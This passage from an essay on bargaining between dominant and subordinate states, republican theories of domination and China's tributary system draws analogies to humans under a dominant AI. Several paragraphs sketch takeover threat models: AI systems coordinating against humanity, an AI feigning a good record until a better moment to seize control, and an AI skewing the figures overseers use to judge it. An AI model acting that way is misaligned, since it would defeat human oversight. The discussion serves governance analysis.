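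A state that already wins with probability 0.95 can gain at most 5 more percentage points. Under Powell's condition, S would fight to prevent that gain only if war destroyed less than about 5 per cent of the pie. Otherwise the shift happens peacefully and S's ceiling falls. The danger is greater while the gap is opening. If one side's chances are about to rise from 0.50 to 0.95, the other prefers to fight immediately unless war would destroy more than about 31 per cent of the pie.

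A vassal that is catching up faces the opposite danger. If D's chance of winning is about to fall from 0.95 to 0.80 and war would destroy a tenth of the pie, D does better by attacking now. A vassal that arms quickly could therefore provoke the annexation it was trying to prevent. It might avoid this by giving up some of its new capability, such as a weapons programme, but that reassures D only if the vassal can't rebuild it in secret.

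Powell also describes a reason for war without any shift in power. Deterring an opponent costs money every year, and a state may prefer one war to paying forever. In 1953 President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship. He thought the country might have to consider whether its duty to future generations required starting a war at the best moment.

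Guarding against a self-governing subordinate has a similar cost. If D spends 0.10 on watching S and keeping troops ready, S's ceiling falls from 0.365 to 0.265 when g is 0.30. A weak state therefore gains by being cheap to watch. In these terms, the Ragusan envoys who wept before the sultan and pleaded poverty were telling him that their city was a small prize and no threat.

### How small concessions can end in absorption

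A province pays taxes and also supplies soldiers for the next war. Fearon (1996), in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, studies what happens when the things two states divide also affect their strength the next time they bargain.

State 1 holds a fraction x of the territory. In each period it chooses a new division, which Fearon suggests imagining as a military grab, and state 2 either accepts it or fights. If they fight, state 1 wins with probability p(x), where x is the share it held in the previous period, because it has not had time to turn the new land into military strength. A war eliminates the loser permanently.

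Fearon proves that state 2 doesn't fight early, even though every concession weakens it for the next round. The proof assumes that the states can divide territory as finely as they like, that p(x) has no sudden jumps and that neither state enjoys gambling. State 1 can then always demand a piece of territory small enough that state 2 does as well by giving it up as by fighting. State 2 gets another period of peace, then faces the same choice again with slightly worse odds of winning a war. Fearon calls this "salami tactics", a term he takes from the strategist Thomas Schelling.

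In the simplest version, a state's chance of winning equals its share of the land. Each year, state 1 then takes a share of the land equal to c₂(1 − δ)², where c₂ is state 2's loss from fighting. If that loss equals one year's yield from the whole territory (c₂ = 1) and δ = 0.9, state 1 takes 1 per cent of the land each year. If state 2 began with half the land, it disappears after 50 years without a battle.

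If the two states were dividing something that didn't affect their strength, state 1 could take 10 per cent in the first year and would then take no more. When a concession would weaken state 2, it resists harder and gives up less at a time, but it has to keep conceding. Of the five domains of self-rule, defence, foreign policy and taxes plainly affect future strength. Family law and religious custom mostly don't, so a subordinate might make a single concession on those two and keep what remains of them.

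Whether the slicing stops depends on how much extra territory improves a state's odds of winning a war. Suppose each extra percentage point of land adds only half a point to the chance of winning. Fearon calls this defence dominance, because even a small state can defend itself fairly well. With the same c₂ and δ, state 1 ends up with 70 per cent of the land from almost any starting division. If state 2 began with only 5 per cent, it would still have a 27.5 per cent chance of winning a war, and state 1 would give land back until state 2 held 30 per cent.

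Now suppose that, near an even split, each extra percentage point of land adds two points to the chance of winning (offence dominance). If state 1 starts with more than 40 per cent of the land, it absorbs state 2 completely. If it starts with less, it has to keep conceding land until it holds only a tenth.

State 1 keeps that last tenth because it makes the proposals. State 2 would have to start a war to take it, and it isn't worth a war. State 2 can only accept or fight, so it has no such protection, and once it is weak enough it gives up its sovereignty without a war. Fearon relates this to Paul Kecskemeti's observation that defeated states often keep some bargaining power after losing their armies, because the victor would have to use force to reverse each small thing they do. A subordinate that handles its own daily administration can do many such small things.

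Fearon doesn't include the cost of governing what state 1 absorbs, and that cost could also stop the slicing. Suppose a district already sends D 75 per cent of its yield as tribute, and D would keep only 70 per cent after annexing the district and paying to govern it. D would lose revenue by annexing it, even if nobody resisted. Heavy tribute may therefore make annexation less likely.

The prediction changes from gradual surrender to war when state 1 cannot take a thin slice. Some things can't be divided, and some small pieces of land, such as a river, a mountain pass or a line of forts, can abruptly change the military balance. Fearon mentions the Golan Heights. State 1 might promise not to exploit its new position after crossing a river, but state 2 has no reason to believe it and may prefer to fight while it still holds the riverbank.

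In Fearon's version, a jump of any size in the probability of winning can cause war if the states are patient enough. Powell shows that this result depends on treating the damage from war as a one-time loss, which is trivial compared with an endless future. If war destroys a fraction d of everything from then on, only a jump of at least d/(1 − d) ensures war. With d at 0.10, that is again about 11 percentage points, and most rivers probably don't change the probability of winning that much.

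War also requires one side to prefer fighting to living with the present division forever. Fearon finds that this happens when power is moderately unequal. If the inequality is extreme, the strong state already has nearly everything and little reason to fight for the rest. When the issue can be divided only in lumps and both states are patient, the division stays where it is, because the weak state would rather fight than give up another lump and the strong state would rather go without it than fight. So a very weak state might keep a core of self-rule that it would fight for and that its suzerain cannot take piece by piece.

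### Why weak states refuse strong ones

In Fearon's model, a weak state knows exactly what it faces and gives in to each small demand, but actual weak states often refuse. *Goliath's Curse* (Sechser 2010) explains these refusals by reputation. A government that gives in to one threat shows that threats work on it, so it has to expect more. This worry grows with the challenger's strength, because a strong challenger can easily return with another threat.

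Suppose a state would lose 5 by fighting, and its neighbour demands an island worth 2. If this will be the only demand, the state should hand over the island. But if it expects the concession to invite further demands that will take another 4, it would lose 6 by giving in, so it should refuse. The neighbour could still get the island by offering a little more than 1 in return, or it could demand less. Sechser argues that strong challengers are more likely to underestimate how much a concession harms the target's reputation, so they offer too little in return.

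His data, in Sechser (2011), *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001*, cover 210 episodes in which one state explicitly demanded that another change something material and threatened force if it didn't. The targets complied fully in 87 of them, about 41 per cent.

| Challenger | Episodes | Full compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Spent more on its military than the target | 163 | 36.2% |
| Did not spend more | 47 | 59.6% |
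| Had nuclear weapons when the target had none | 33 | 18.2% |
| Had no such nuclear advantage | 177 | 45.8% |

The stronger challengers did worse on both measures. Sechser cautions that each comparison covers only two variables and can't replace an analysis that controls for other differences between the episodes. For instance, strong states may make larger demands. He develops that possibility in a later chapter, *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion*, where greater power makes a challenger bolder and more likely to ask for too much. *Coercion, Survival, and War* also attributes the failures to the demands, some of which are so severe that meeting them would endanger the weaker state.

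All of these explanations fit Sechser's example. In 1939 Stalin wanted to protect Leningrad from a German attack through Finland. He demanded a naval base at Hankö, a new border on the Karelian isthmus and several islands in the Gulf of Finland. The Finns offered some concessions but refused the full demands, and Soviet forces invaded on 30 November. The war killed perhaps 127,000 Soviet soldiers. Finland held out for more than three months and then ceded more territory than Stalin had demanded.

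A state can refuse a demand and still lose what the challenger wanted. Sechser's dataset counts a threat as a failure if the target refuses, even if the challenger then takes everything by force. It leaves out cases where a state seized something before demanding that its neighbour accept the loss, which are the cases Fearon's model describes. It also leaves out unstated demands, though a vassal may obey many of them. Strong states' low success rates with open ultimatums therefore don't show that quieter encroachment fails.

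The Finnish war raises a problem for the view that a dominant state ends self-rule only when it gains by doing so. Stalin expected an easy victory. A dominant state can attack because it has underestimated how hard the war will be, and the subordinate then suffers even if the attacker comes to regret it.

### Ruling through a local agent

If direct rule is wasteful, the dominant state has to give local rulers a reason to govern well on its behalf. Padró i Miquel and Yared, in *The Political Economy of Indirect Control* (2012), model a government that relies on a local authority to prevent disturbances such as riots, banditry or tax evasion. The local authority is better placed than the government to prevent them but would rather not make the effort.

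In each period, the government either leaves the local ruler in charge or intervenes. If it leaves him in charge, he chooses privately whether to work hard to prevent disturbances. Large disturbances are more likely when he doesn't, but they sometimes happen anyway, so the government can't tell negligence from bad luck. If it intervenes, it controls disturbances itself and chooses how much force to use, and more force hurts both sides. Neither side can commit to any future action.

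If the ruler and the government dealt with each other only once, the ruler would have no reason to work and the government would intervene with as little force as possible. If they deal with each other repeatedly, they can do better. The best arrangement alternates between periods when the ruler works hard and the government doesn't intervene, and periods when the government punishes the ruler after large disturbances.

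Padró i Miquel and Yared prove that costly interventions recur even under this best arrangement. Suppose large riots break out in one year in 20 when the ruler works hard to prevent them and in one year in four when he doesn't. If the government never punished him after a riot, he would stop working hard. The government therefore does punish him after riots, which keeps him working. The riots that still occur are bad luck, so every intervention punishes a ruler who was doing what the government wanted.

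Interventions are also temporary. If the government could commit itself, it would threaten to intervene forever, since that would frighten the ruler most. But harsh force is a burden on the government too, and a permanent intervention would give it nothing in return. It uses such force only because it expects the ruler to cooperate again afterwards. The harsher the intervention, the sooner that cooperation has to resume. Beyond a certain intensity, the shorter duration outweighs the added force, and the punishment as a whole becomes easier for the ruler to bear.

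The model also separates how often the government intervenes from how harshly it does so. If the government can use force more easily, as when a suzerain acquires better weapons, or if disturbances become more damaging to it, interventions become harsher but no more likely. If the ruler's task becomes harder, as when a vassal's people become harder to govern, interventions become harsher, more frequent and shorter.

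The Roman Empire controlled client states along its borders with subsidies, favours and the threat of invasion. Padró i Miquel and Yared cite the strategist Edward Luttwak on Ottoman rule. He writes that the Turks were too few to hunt down rebels, so they made village chiefs and town notables hand them over, and that "a massacre once in a while remained an effective warning for decades". Padró i Miquel and Yared also discuss the Israeli–Palestinian conflict and the Chechen wars. These cases illustrate the model but don't test whether governments choose interventions as it predicts.

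The most important assumption for self-rule is that the local ruler has an advantage in keeping order. The model doesn't explain where this advantage comes from or how long it will last. If the government learned to prevent riots as easily as he does, it would have no reason to tolerate his occasional failures, and the fall in g would lead it to remove him even if he had served perfectly.

### When restraint pays

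Lake's supporters can reply that this view treats each seizure as a separate transaction, when a dominant state usually deals with several subordinates for years and each can see how it treats the others.

Suppose that annexing one subordinate would bring D an extra 3 a year, and that each of the others is worth 2 a year to D while it complies willingly. If D has only one other subordinate, it can lose at most 2 by annexing, so it annexes. If it has nine others and expects at least two of them to stop cooperating, it expects to lose at least 4, so it does better by not annexing. This restraint depends on subordinates noticing what happens to one another and being able to respond, and doesn't require goodwill from D.

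A defender of the cost view can accept the whole argument and add the lost cooperation to c_D. In the earlier example with g at 0.10, a loss of 0.20 elsewhere would raise S's ceiling from 0.175 to 0.375. The two sides would then disagree only about how large such losses are. They could be large if subordinates obey partly out of belief, as Lake thinks. If subordinates obey only out of fear, an annexation might make them more obedient.

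*Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro 2021) argues that a threat works only if the target believes it will be left alone once it complies. Greater power makes the threat more believable but this assurance less so. Strong states therefore have another reason for restraint, since they need a reputation for it to get what they want without fighting. This fits Sechser's account of why their demands fail. The paper's evidence comes from a survey experiment on how Americans respond to a hypothetical dispute with China, so it covers citizens' reactions, not governments' decisions.

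Reputation restrains D less if the other subordinates respond slowly. In the example above, if δ is 0.9 and exactly two subordinates withdraw, D still loses by annexing if they withdraw within two years, but if they take three years or more, the early gains outweigh the later losses. Reputation also works poorly against small encroachments, because other subordinates may not agree that taking one more customs post is an abuse. Vattel's advice that a weak state should write the limits of protection into the treaty therefore has some practical value, since a written limit makes a small breach easier for others to recognise.

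A long future has mixed effects for the weaker side. Fearon's *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998) separates the problem of agreeing on terms from the problem of keeping to them. States that expect to deal with each other for a long time have more reason to keep an agreement, but also more reason to hold out for favourable terms, because they will live under them for longer.

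A ruler with many subordinates may also crush one that asks for more freedom, hoping that a reputation for toughness will discourage the others. Treisman argues in *Rational Appeasement* (2004) that this is often a mistake. On his reading, Britain apparently slowed the break-up of its empire by conceding selectively, while Habsburg Spain hastened its decline by fighting for its reputation regardless of the cost.

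## The view that self-rule at another's discretion is not freedom

A vassal that pays a light tribute and runs its own courts has done well by the standards of the bargaining model. Republican political philosophers think it may still be unfree. It keeps its courts only because the overlord lets it, and they would object to that even if the overlord were kind and had never interfered. (Republicanism in this sense is a tradition of thought about freedom that goes back to ancient Rome. It has nothing to do with modern parties of that name.)

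### The kindly master

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy links the tradition's recent revival to the historian Quentin Skinner and the philosopher Philip Pettit. A standard example is a slave whose benevolent master lets him do whatever he likes. Pettit's *Domination and Subordination* (2026) explains that for the Romans he was still unfree, because a slave was someone who depended on the will of a master, the *dominus*, however much latitude the master gave him. The slave in the example would be free if freedom meant only that other people leave you alone.

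Pettit's version of the theory separates interference from domination. One agent interferes with another's choice by removing an option, attaching a penalty to it, misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. It dominates the other if it can interfere more or less at will, even if it never does. Suppose an employer could fire a worker for talking about politics but lets her say what she likes at election time. On Pettit's view, she speaks by permission, so she isn't free in that choice.

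In Pettit's theory, one party can also interfere with another without dominating it. *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (Simpson, 2017) illustrates this with a drinker who gives a friend the key to his drinks cabinet and makes her promise to return it only 24 hours after he asks. She restricts him, but on his terms. If she held the key back for reasons of her own, even out of concern for his health, she would dominate him. Similarly, the stronger state in a hierarchy can run a weaker state's defence without dominating that state in Pettit's sense, provided the weaker state set the terms and can end the arrangement.

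Pettit thinks people need enough security in their important choices, though not complete protection, to look others in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. Law provides most of this security, and social norms can supply some of the rest. The Ragusan envoys who wept before the sultan would have fallen well short of this standard. Simpson quotes Pettit's remark that people can't free themselves by "cozying up to the powerful and keeping them sweet". Domination comes in degrees, depending on how easily the stronger party can interfere, how many choices it can interfere in, and how much those choices matter.

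### When a state is unfree

Pettit applied the idea to relations between states in his 2010 article *A Republican Law of Peoples*. He argued that peoples with representative governments should be free from domination by other states and by international bodies, and should help less fortunate peoples reach the same position. On this view, even a well-treated vassal is unfree unless it can contest and check what its overlord does. Vattel would call a vassal sovereign if it governed itself as it pleased, but Pettit would also ask whether the overlord could stop it from doing so.

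Limiting the claim to representative states would exclude most historical vassals, since kings or closed elites ruled nearly all of them. *The Domination of States*, a 2016 article, rejects this limit because whoever dominates a state also dominates its people, at least in their basic power to form their own government. This seems right, since a sultan who could overrule Ragusa's patricians could also have overruled any more democratic council that replaced them.

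The dominating party needn't be a state. Laborde and Ronzoni argue in *What is a Free State?* that globalisation has given non-state actors new opportunities to dominate states. Pettit defines an agent as any system that uses its representations of the world to achieve its goals reliably in varying circumstances. A dominant AI would meet that definition.

The losses that protect a vassal in the bargaining model, by making takeover less attractive, only partly satisfy the republican demand. The waste of direct rule limits a suzerain's power to take over, but the vassal doesn't control that waste, and the suzerain can reduce it. The loss of legitimacy that Lake emphasises would be a better check if other subordinates were ready to act on it. An ally who would come when called might also protect the vassal, but the vassal would then depend on the ally's will as well. Critics of Pettit have based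 a general objection on such dependence.

### The coalition objection

Simpson imagines three masters and a slave. No master can interfere with the slave alone, but any two can together. At first, one master is ready to attack and the other two refuse out of benevolence. If either of those two changed her mind, the attack would follow, so the slave depends on both. Now suppose the hostile master becomes benevolent too. The slave is safer, because two masters would have to turn against him, but only the masters' goodwill restrains them. Pettit says that goodwill isn't enough for freedom when there is one master, and Simpson sees no reason why it should be enough when there are three.

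Anyone who lives among other people is in a similar position, since some group could always overpower them. A state can protect individuals from such groups, but then something has to restrain the state. Pettit relies on the people's readiness to resist it, through protest and, in the last resort, revolution. Simpson replies that this leaves nobody free. If citizens who haven't yet organised already have the power to control the government, they also have the power to overpower any one of their fellow citizens. If they don't have it, the state dominates everyone. The philosopher Niko Kolodny has pressed a similar objection, and Dowding calls the difficulty "the coalition problem" in *Republican freedom, rights, and the coalition problem*.

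Pettit answers by distinguishing an existing agent that could interfere with you now from the possibility that such an agent might come into being. Only the existing agent dominates you. Strangers who could overpower you, but have no idea that they would support one another, are not yet such an agent. Pettit contrasts them with a café full of hostile racists, who dominate a customer who walks in if each knows that the others would back him in taunting the customer or telling the customer to get out.

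This reply answers much of the objection. Citizens with a tradition of resistance may know that they would back one another against a tyrannical government, but have no such understanding about attacking a neighbour. However, the difference between the two cases then lies in the citizens' attitudes, so the reply does not refute Simpson's conclusion that freedom rests partly on other people's civic virtue.

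A vassal's complaint doesn't depend on a hypothetical coalition, because the suzerain already exists, has an army and knows that it does. The objection matters more for the remedy, because weak states that unite to restrain a strong one could also turn on one of their own members, much as the OAS turned on Cuba in 1964. With AI, much would depend on whether separate systems could coordinate and knew that they could. If a thousand systems were each too weak to defeat humanity and didn't know that the others would join in, they would create a risk of domination without yet dominating anyone. Simpson remarks in passing that machines might one day offer protection that depends on nobody's will, but protection by a dominant AI with its own aims would depend on the AI's will.

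### Whether a good record is enough

Some critics think a weak party should care how likely interference is, not who has the power to interfere. Simpson cites the philosophers Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer for the view that expected non-interference over time captures everything valuable in republican freedom. Kramer imagines a gentle giant who could overpower all his neighbours but lives as a recluse. He thinks the giant dominates his neighbours but they are no less free for it. A weak state with only one great power within reach might reasonably be content if that power behaved like the giant.

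Pettit can agree that the giant has done nothing wrong. He thinks people can have a complaint about being dominated even when nobody is to blame, and that they can take it to whoever is able to put things right, such as the state. This point is less helpful between states, because a vassal usually has nobody above its suzerain to complain to.

Kolodny thinks the real wrong is inferiority. On his account, as Pettit describes it, a stronger person doesn't become your superior unless he exercises or endorses his power, or you submit to it. Pettit's counterexample is Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, in which law and culture give Torvald power over his wife, Nora. If Torvald were entirely well-meaning and regretted having this power, Kolodny's theory would imply that Nora's problem was solved, even though the law still gave him the power. Kolodny also limits inferiority to relations between natural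 persons. Read strictly, this means nobody could be inferior to an AI, though Kolodny accepts that subjection to an alien power may also be objectionable.

Pettit agrees that the probability of interference matters, but he thinks being in someone's power is objectionable for a separate reason, which remains however unlikely interference becomes. Argument probably won't persuade a reader who doesn't share that intuition. Even so, someone who cares only about being left alone has a practical reason to want control.

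A ruler's goodwill ends with his death, and his successor may not share it. Suppose the present sultan would never seize a well-treated vassal, but each new sultan has a 25 per cent chance of being greedy enough to do so. The vassal then has only about a 24 per cent chance of getting through the next five successions unharmed (0.75 to the power 5). A check that stopped four out of five greedy sultans would reduce the risk at each succession to 5 per cent and raise the vassal's chance of getting through all five to about 77 per cent.

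An AI whose aims never changed would have no successions, which would weaken this argument. Humans would still have to work out its aims, though, and an AI waiting for a better moment to take over could have as good a record as one that meant to leave people alone.

### Rost's six tests of a superintelligent authority

Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, asks whether an AI far more capable than any human institution could hold political authority on acceptable terms. He considers a case in which a constitution gives a single AI a limited job, such as checking that states comply with treaties. Human governments keep all their other powers, can suspend or dissolve the AI's role, and must periodically renew it. He also assumes that the AI at least tries to do its job. Rost tests this arrangement on six dimensions, each of which he treats as necessary.

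| Dimension | What it asks | Type of failure | What might repair it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Can citizens assess the reasons for the AI's decisions? | Structural | New political theory |
| Accountability | Can humans see what it does, make it justify itself and penalise it? | Contingent | Technical progress |
| Corrigibility | Can humans correct it or shut it down? | Contingent, though open to dispute | Technical progress |
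| Non-domination | Can the people it governs contest and control what it does? | Structural | New political theory |
| Subsidiarity | Does it act only where lower levels of government can't cope? | Structural | Better institutional design |
| Resilience | Can government carry on if it fails? | Structural | Better institutional design |

Rost calls a failure structural if any version of the arrangement would share it. He thinks design might repair two of the four failures. Independent reviewers could enforce the limits of the AI's mandate, which would help with subsidiarity, and several AI systems could check one another, so that the failure of one would not bring down the rest. Legitimacy is harder because the AI's decisions may depend on reasoning that no human could follow even with full access to it. If the reasoning were only hidden, better tools could reveal it, and Rost would reclassify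 the failure as contingent. Non-domination fails because the AI's power comes from the capability gap itself, which reforming the institution would not remove.

Corrigibility requires the AI to accept limits it could overcome. Rost's closest historical parallel is the Roman dictatorship. Cincinnatus received full authority in 458 BC, ended a military crisis within sixteen days and resigned. The people around him expected him to give up power and could have punished him for keeping it. A superintelligent AI might not be under that kind of pressure.

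Rost's account of subsidiarity resembles Fearon's salami tactics in that humans might lose self-rule gradually, but the motive would be satisfaction with the AI's work rather than fear of war. Legislatures might give the AI a second job because it did the first one well. The AI might also step outside its mandate in a crisis and win approval afterwards because the intervention worked.

Rost's most original claim is that the checks weaken together. A central bank that explains itself badly may still have to answer to a legislature that can replace its leaders, and its overseers know enough to judge its work, so one weak check doesn't disable the others. With a superintelligent AI, citizens would need to understand its reasons, overseers to evaluate its performance, and the governed to contest its decisions. Rost thinks all of these depend on humans being able to judge the AI independently.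 Suppose, for illustration, that three checks each miss one abuse in ten. If they fail independently, all three will miss the same abuse only once in a thousand times, but if they fail together, that rises to one in ten.

Rost's argument is conceptual, and part of its conclusion follows from a definition. He calls a capability gap "radical" when it leaves overseers too little independent judgement for the existing checks to work, so a radical gap must weaken those checks. How large a gap would have this effect remains open, and he has no measurements to settle it. He does answer another charge of circularity, that standards taken from democratic theory were bound to condemn a superhuman ruler. He replies that the same standards give mixed results for existing institutions, and that central banks largely meet the standard for accountability.

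Some checks also need less understanding than others. The Ragusans could have noticed an Ottoman garrison in their fort without following the sultan's reasoning. Humans could probably tell if an AI had seized a power station, but they might not notice if it had skewed the figures they used to judge its work. Rost worries about this second kind of abuse, and suggests restricting such an AI to areas where people can judge it by results. The checks therefore seem most likely to fail together when the abuse is subtle.

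Rost's explanation of why non-domination fails is only partly convincing. He thinks Pettit's theory fails because it assumes that rulers and ruled have similar minds. But suzerains and vassals did have similar minds, and a vassal could often see exactly what its suzerain was doing and still be unable to stop it. A large enough gap in power is sufficient for domination. Pettit's theory clearly implies that vassals and humans under a dominant AI are both unfree, but it doesn't provide a way for them to become free while the gap lasts.

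### Two standards for judging self-rule

Historical cases can help with both sides of this dispute if we judge them by two standards. The first is self-rule in practice, meaning how much the subordinate controlled in each of the five domains, and for how long. The second is self-rule that the subordinate could defend, meaning it could contest an encroachment and make the dominant state back down or face consequences, without relying on that state's goodwill.

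A state can do well on one standard and badly on the other. Ragusa governed itself for centuries, but its envoys' pleading suggests that it had limited means to hold the sultan to the bargain. Its trade and its ties to the papacy and Spain probably helped. France, by contrast, gave up some control of its defence when it joined NATO's integrated command, but was able to take it back in 1966.

The second standard is harder to apply because, if a suzerain never put pressure on a vassal, we can't easily tell whether it was unable to or didn't care. The best evidence comes from occasions when the suzerain wanted something badly and the vassal refused.

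## Did China's tributaries govern themselves?

Korea and Vietnam sent tribute to China for centuries and governed themselves for most of that time. Their kings acknowledged the Chinese emperor as their superior under both the Ming dynasty (1368–1644) and the Qing (1644–1912). China was many times larger than either country and could send hundreds of thousands of soldiers to war, but it usually left them alone. Some scholars think it did so because both sides accepted their ranks as legitimate, much as Lake's theory would suggest. Others think China had learned how difficult and expensive conquest would be.

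### How tribute worked

A tributary's new king asked the Chinese emperor to invest him, which meant confirming him as the lawful ruler. He also accepted the emperor's calendar, dated his letters to China by the year of the emperor's reign, and sent regular missions to the Chinese capital. *War, Rebellion, and Intervention under Hierarchy* (Kang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2018) counts 74 Vietnamese missions under the Ming, or one every 3.7 years, and 42 between 1644 and 1839, or one every 4.6 years. A mission could include hundreds of scholars, interpreters and physicians, who travelled for months and then typically spent half a year in Beijing.

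At court the envoys performed the kowtow, kneeling three times and touching their heads to the ground nine times. They also presented products of their own country as tribute. According to China Hands' *Evolutionary History of the Chinese Tributary System* (2025), the emperor often gave back silk, gold and other gifts worth more than the tribute. China therefore made little or no money from the exchange, unlike the sultan who taxed Ragusa. But tribute could be heavier, as when early Ming emperors demanded horses, young women and eunuchs from Korea.

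Paying tribute also gave states the right to trade with China. The Ming let Japan trade only through tribute missions. In the early fifteenth century the shogun Ashikaga Yoshimitsu wanted the revenue, so he signed himself "subject, the king of Japan", as the political scientist Victoria Hui (2017) recounts in her conference paper *East Asia’s Uneasy Long Peace in Historical Perspective*. Later generations of the Japanese elite denounced him for it. Ryukyu, an island kingdom that is now Japan's Okinawa prefecture, owed a mission every two years but kept sending extra ships on the pretext of paying tribute.

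In *The Chinese Tributary System and Traditional International Order in East Asia*, Chen (2020) argues that the rulers of Korea and Vietnam paid tribute because they wanted security and Chinese recognition, which strengthened their claim to the throne. He doesn't think trade explains the tribute, since Korean and Vietnamese merchants could trade privately across the border.

Chen also describes a regular exchange of official letters about smaller matters. In 1701 Korea complained that Chinese boats were fishing off its coast, and the Ministry of Rites in Beijing ordered local officials to investigate and punish the offenders. In 1831 Chinese villagers looted a wrecked Korean merchant ship. The county magistrate arrested five of them, and the emperor ordered compensation for the goods still missing. On matters like these, a tributary could complain about Chinese subjects and get redress, at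 least when the emperor had no reason to refuse.

### What the tributaries controlled

Korea and Vietnam kept most of their authority in all five domains of self-rule. Ryukyu kept much less after 1609, when the Japanese domain of Satsuma became its second overlord.

| Domain | Korea | Vietnam | Ryukyu after 1609 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign policy | Own, but had to abandon the Ming in 1637 | Own | Under Satsuma's supervision, including its missions to China |
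| Defence | Own army, with Qing restrictions from 1637 | Own | Dependent on Satsuma |
| Succession | Own choice, then Chinese investiture | Own, often by civil war, then Chinese investiture | Own royal line, with Satsuma's approval and Chinese investiture |
| Taxes | Own, less tribute | Own, less tribute | Own, less a yearly payment to Satsuma |
| Internal law | Own, with joint trials for some border crimes | Own | Mostly own, within Satsuma's rules |

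Korea and Vietnam had lesser tributaries of their own. Korea built a vassal-like relationship with the Japanese island of Tsushima, and Vietnam took tribute from Champa, a kingdom to its south whose land it was slowly absorbing.

Chinese emperors seldom used investiture to choose a tributary's king, though it could have given them great influence over the succession. Yi Songgye, the general who founded Korea's Chosŏn dynasty in 1392, reigned without ever receiving investiture from the Ming. In Vietnam, the winner of a civil war usually asked for investiture afterwards and got it. Gia Long proclaimed himself emperor in 1802 and then sent envoys asking the Qing to recognise him, so he was an emperor at home but a king in his dealings with Beijing. However, a dynasty that had lost the throne could ask China to restore it, and China's two major military interventions in Vietnam between 1365 and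 1789 both began with such a request.

Ryukyu remained a Chinese tributary even after Satsuma, a Japanese domain, took control of it. In 1609 Satsuma invaded with about 3,000 men and captured King Shō Nei, who had to swear loyalty before he could go home. Satsuma annexed the kingdom's northern islands, surveyed the rest for tax and kept officials in the port of Naha. But it left the monarchy in place, largely because China would trade with a tributary kingdom and would not have accepted the same missions from a Japanese province. When Chinese envoys came to invest a king, Satsuma's officials moved out of sight and the Ryukyuans hid signs of Japanese control.

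The kings of Ryukyu paid tribute to both China and Satsuma for more than 250 years. Satsuma probably left them on the throne because it would have lost trade by taking over openly. Chinese protection did little for them. Chen writes that Chinese courts always accepted a duty to keep their tributaries safe, but the Ming sent no army to save Ryukyu when Satsuma invaded in 1609.

### Kang's long peace

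The political scientist David Kang has made the best-known case that the tribute system kept the peace. He explains in *East Asian International Relations* that the smaller states formally acknowledged China's higher rank, while China informally left them a great deal of freedom to run their own affairs.

Kang's book *East Asia Before the West* covers the period from 1368, when the Ming took power, to 1841, during the First Opium War. He counts only two wars among China, Korea, Vietnam and Japan in that time: the Ming invasion and occupation of Vietnam from 1407 to 1428, and the Japanese invasion of Korea from 1592 to 1598. China also fought more than 250 conflicts on its northern and western frontiers, according to a summary of the book by Turchin, a scholar of the rise and fall of empires. Kang's claim is therefore about four settled states with clear borders and a shared written culture,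 not East Asia as a whole. These states rarely fought one another, he argues, but constantly fought the peoples of the steppe.

Kang's total depends on which wars he excludes. According to Hui, the book's table has four more entries: the Manchu conquest of China, the Manchu invasions of Korea, the Chinese conquest of Xinjiang and the Opium War. Kang leaves these out of his total because one side in each was not a "Sinicized" state, meaning one that had adopted Chinese ideas and institutions. He counts the Manchus, a people from northeast of China who founded the Qing dynasty, as nomads when they invade Korea in 1637 but as Chinese when they fight in Xinjiang in 1690. The table also omits the Qing invasion of Vietnam in 1788. Adding that war and the two Manchu invasions of Korea brings the total to five, which is still about one a century. Hui accepts that the region was very peaceful by this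 measure.

A more serious problem is that the list of four peaceful neighbours could not include any state that China had absorbed. Jordan Schneider raised a version of this objection when he interviewed Kang for ChinaTalk. He noted that China had absorbed Tibet, Xinjiang and the kingdoms of Yunnan, and suggested that Korea, Vietnam and Japan may have been too far away to be worth a campaign. Kang answered that their relations with China rested on shared norms and expectations, not just on calculations of power. But he agreed that China's neighbours had worked out how to behave because they had to live beside one enormous state.

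Schneider also read out a passage by the historian Sixiang Wang on how Koreans used those norms. Korean envoys kept telling emperors that China was a moral empire, to convince them that the best way to be imperial was to act as Korea expected. Their flattery was more ambitious than the Ragusans' pleas of poverty, because it gave the emperor a standard he might be embarrassed to break.

### Four centuries of Vietnamese annals

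Many Vietnamese remember their history as a long struggle against Chinese aggression. Kang and colleagues checked this against imperial annals that Vietnamese court scholars began compiling in 1859 and published in 1884. They coded every incident of violence the annals record between 1365 and 1789, noting who took part and what kind of conflict it was. (The article's title runs to 1841, but the data stop in 1789.) The annals give no casualty figures, so the researchers separated wars from border skirmishes by judging whether an incident involved a major mobilisation or an attempt at conquest.

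| Type of conflict | Incidents | Share of incidents | Years in which it occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interstate war | 69 | 24.7% | 39 |
| Border skirmish | 18 | 6.5% | 15 |
| Internal revolt | 100 | 35.8% | 56 |
| Contest for control of the regime | 89 | 31.9% | 64 |
| Conflict not involving a Vietnamese dynasty | 3 | 1.1% | 3 |

About two thirds of the incidents were revolts or struggles for power inside Vietnam. Interstate war occurred in 39 of the 424 years, or 9.2 per cent, although the article's introduction gives 27 years and 7 per cent. Most of the security preparations in the annals concerned rivals within the elite rather than the northern border. Kang and colleagues also found almost no record of Vietnam signalling to China that it was ready to fight, or allying with weaker neighbours against China. The Chams, who might have made useful allies, appealed to China for help against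 Vietnam.

These figures make it hard to believe that Vietnamese rulers lived in constant fear of China. They are weaker evidence that China was harmless, because counting incidents reveals little about how severe they could be. Vietnam survived a hundred revolts, but a single Chinese invasion ended its statehood for twenty years. China was also the most frequent foreign opponent in the data, accounting for 47 of the 83 times the governments of China, Champa and Laos appear as participants.

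Kang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't test whether hierarchy causes peace, because China was Vietnam's superior throughout their period and they have no years without hierarchy to compare. The closest comparison is the Ming occupation, when China replaced tribute with direct rule for two decades. Most of their entries for interstate war come from those years. Kang can take this as a sign that tribute kept the peace, but it could equally mean that the Vietnamese fought until China gave up trying to rule them.

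### The case for cost

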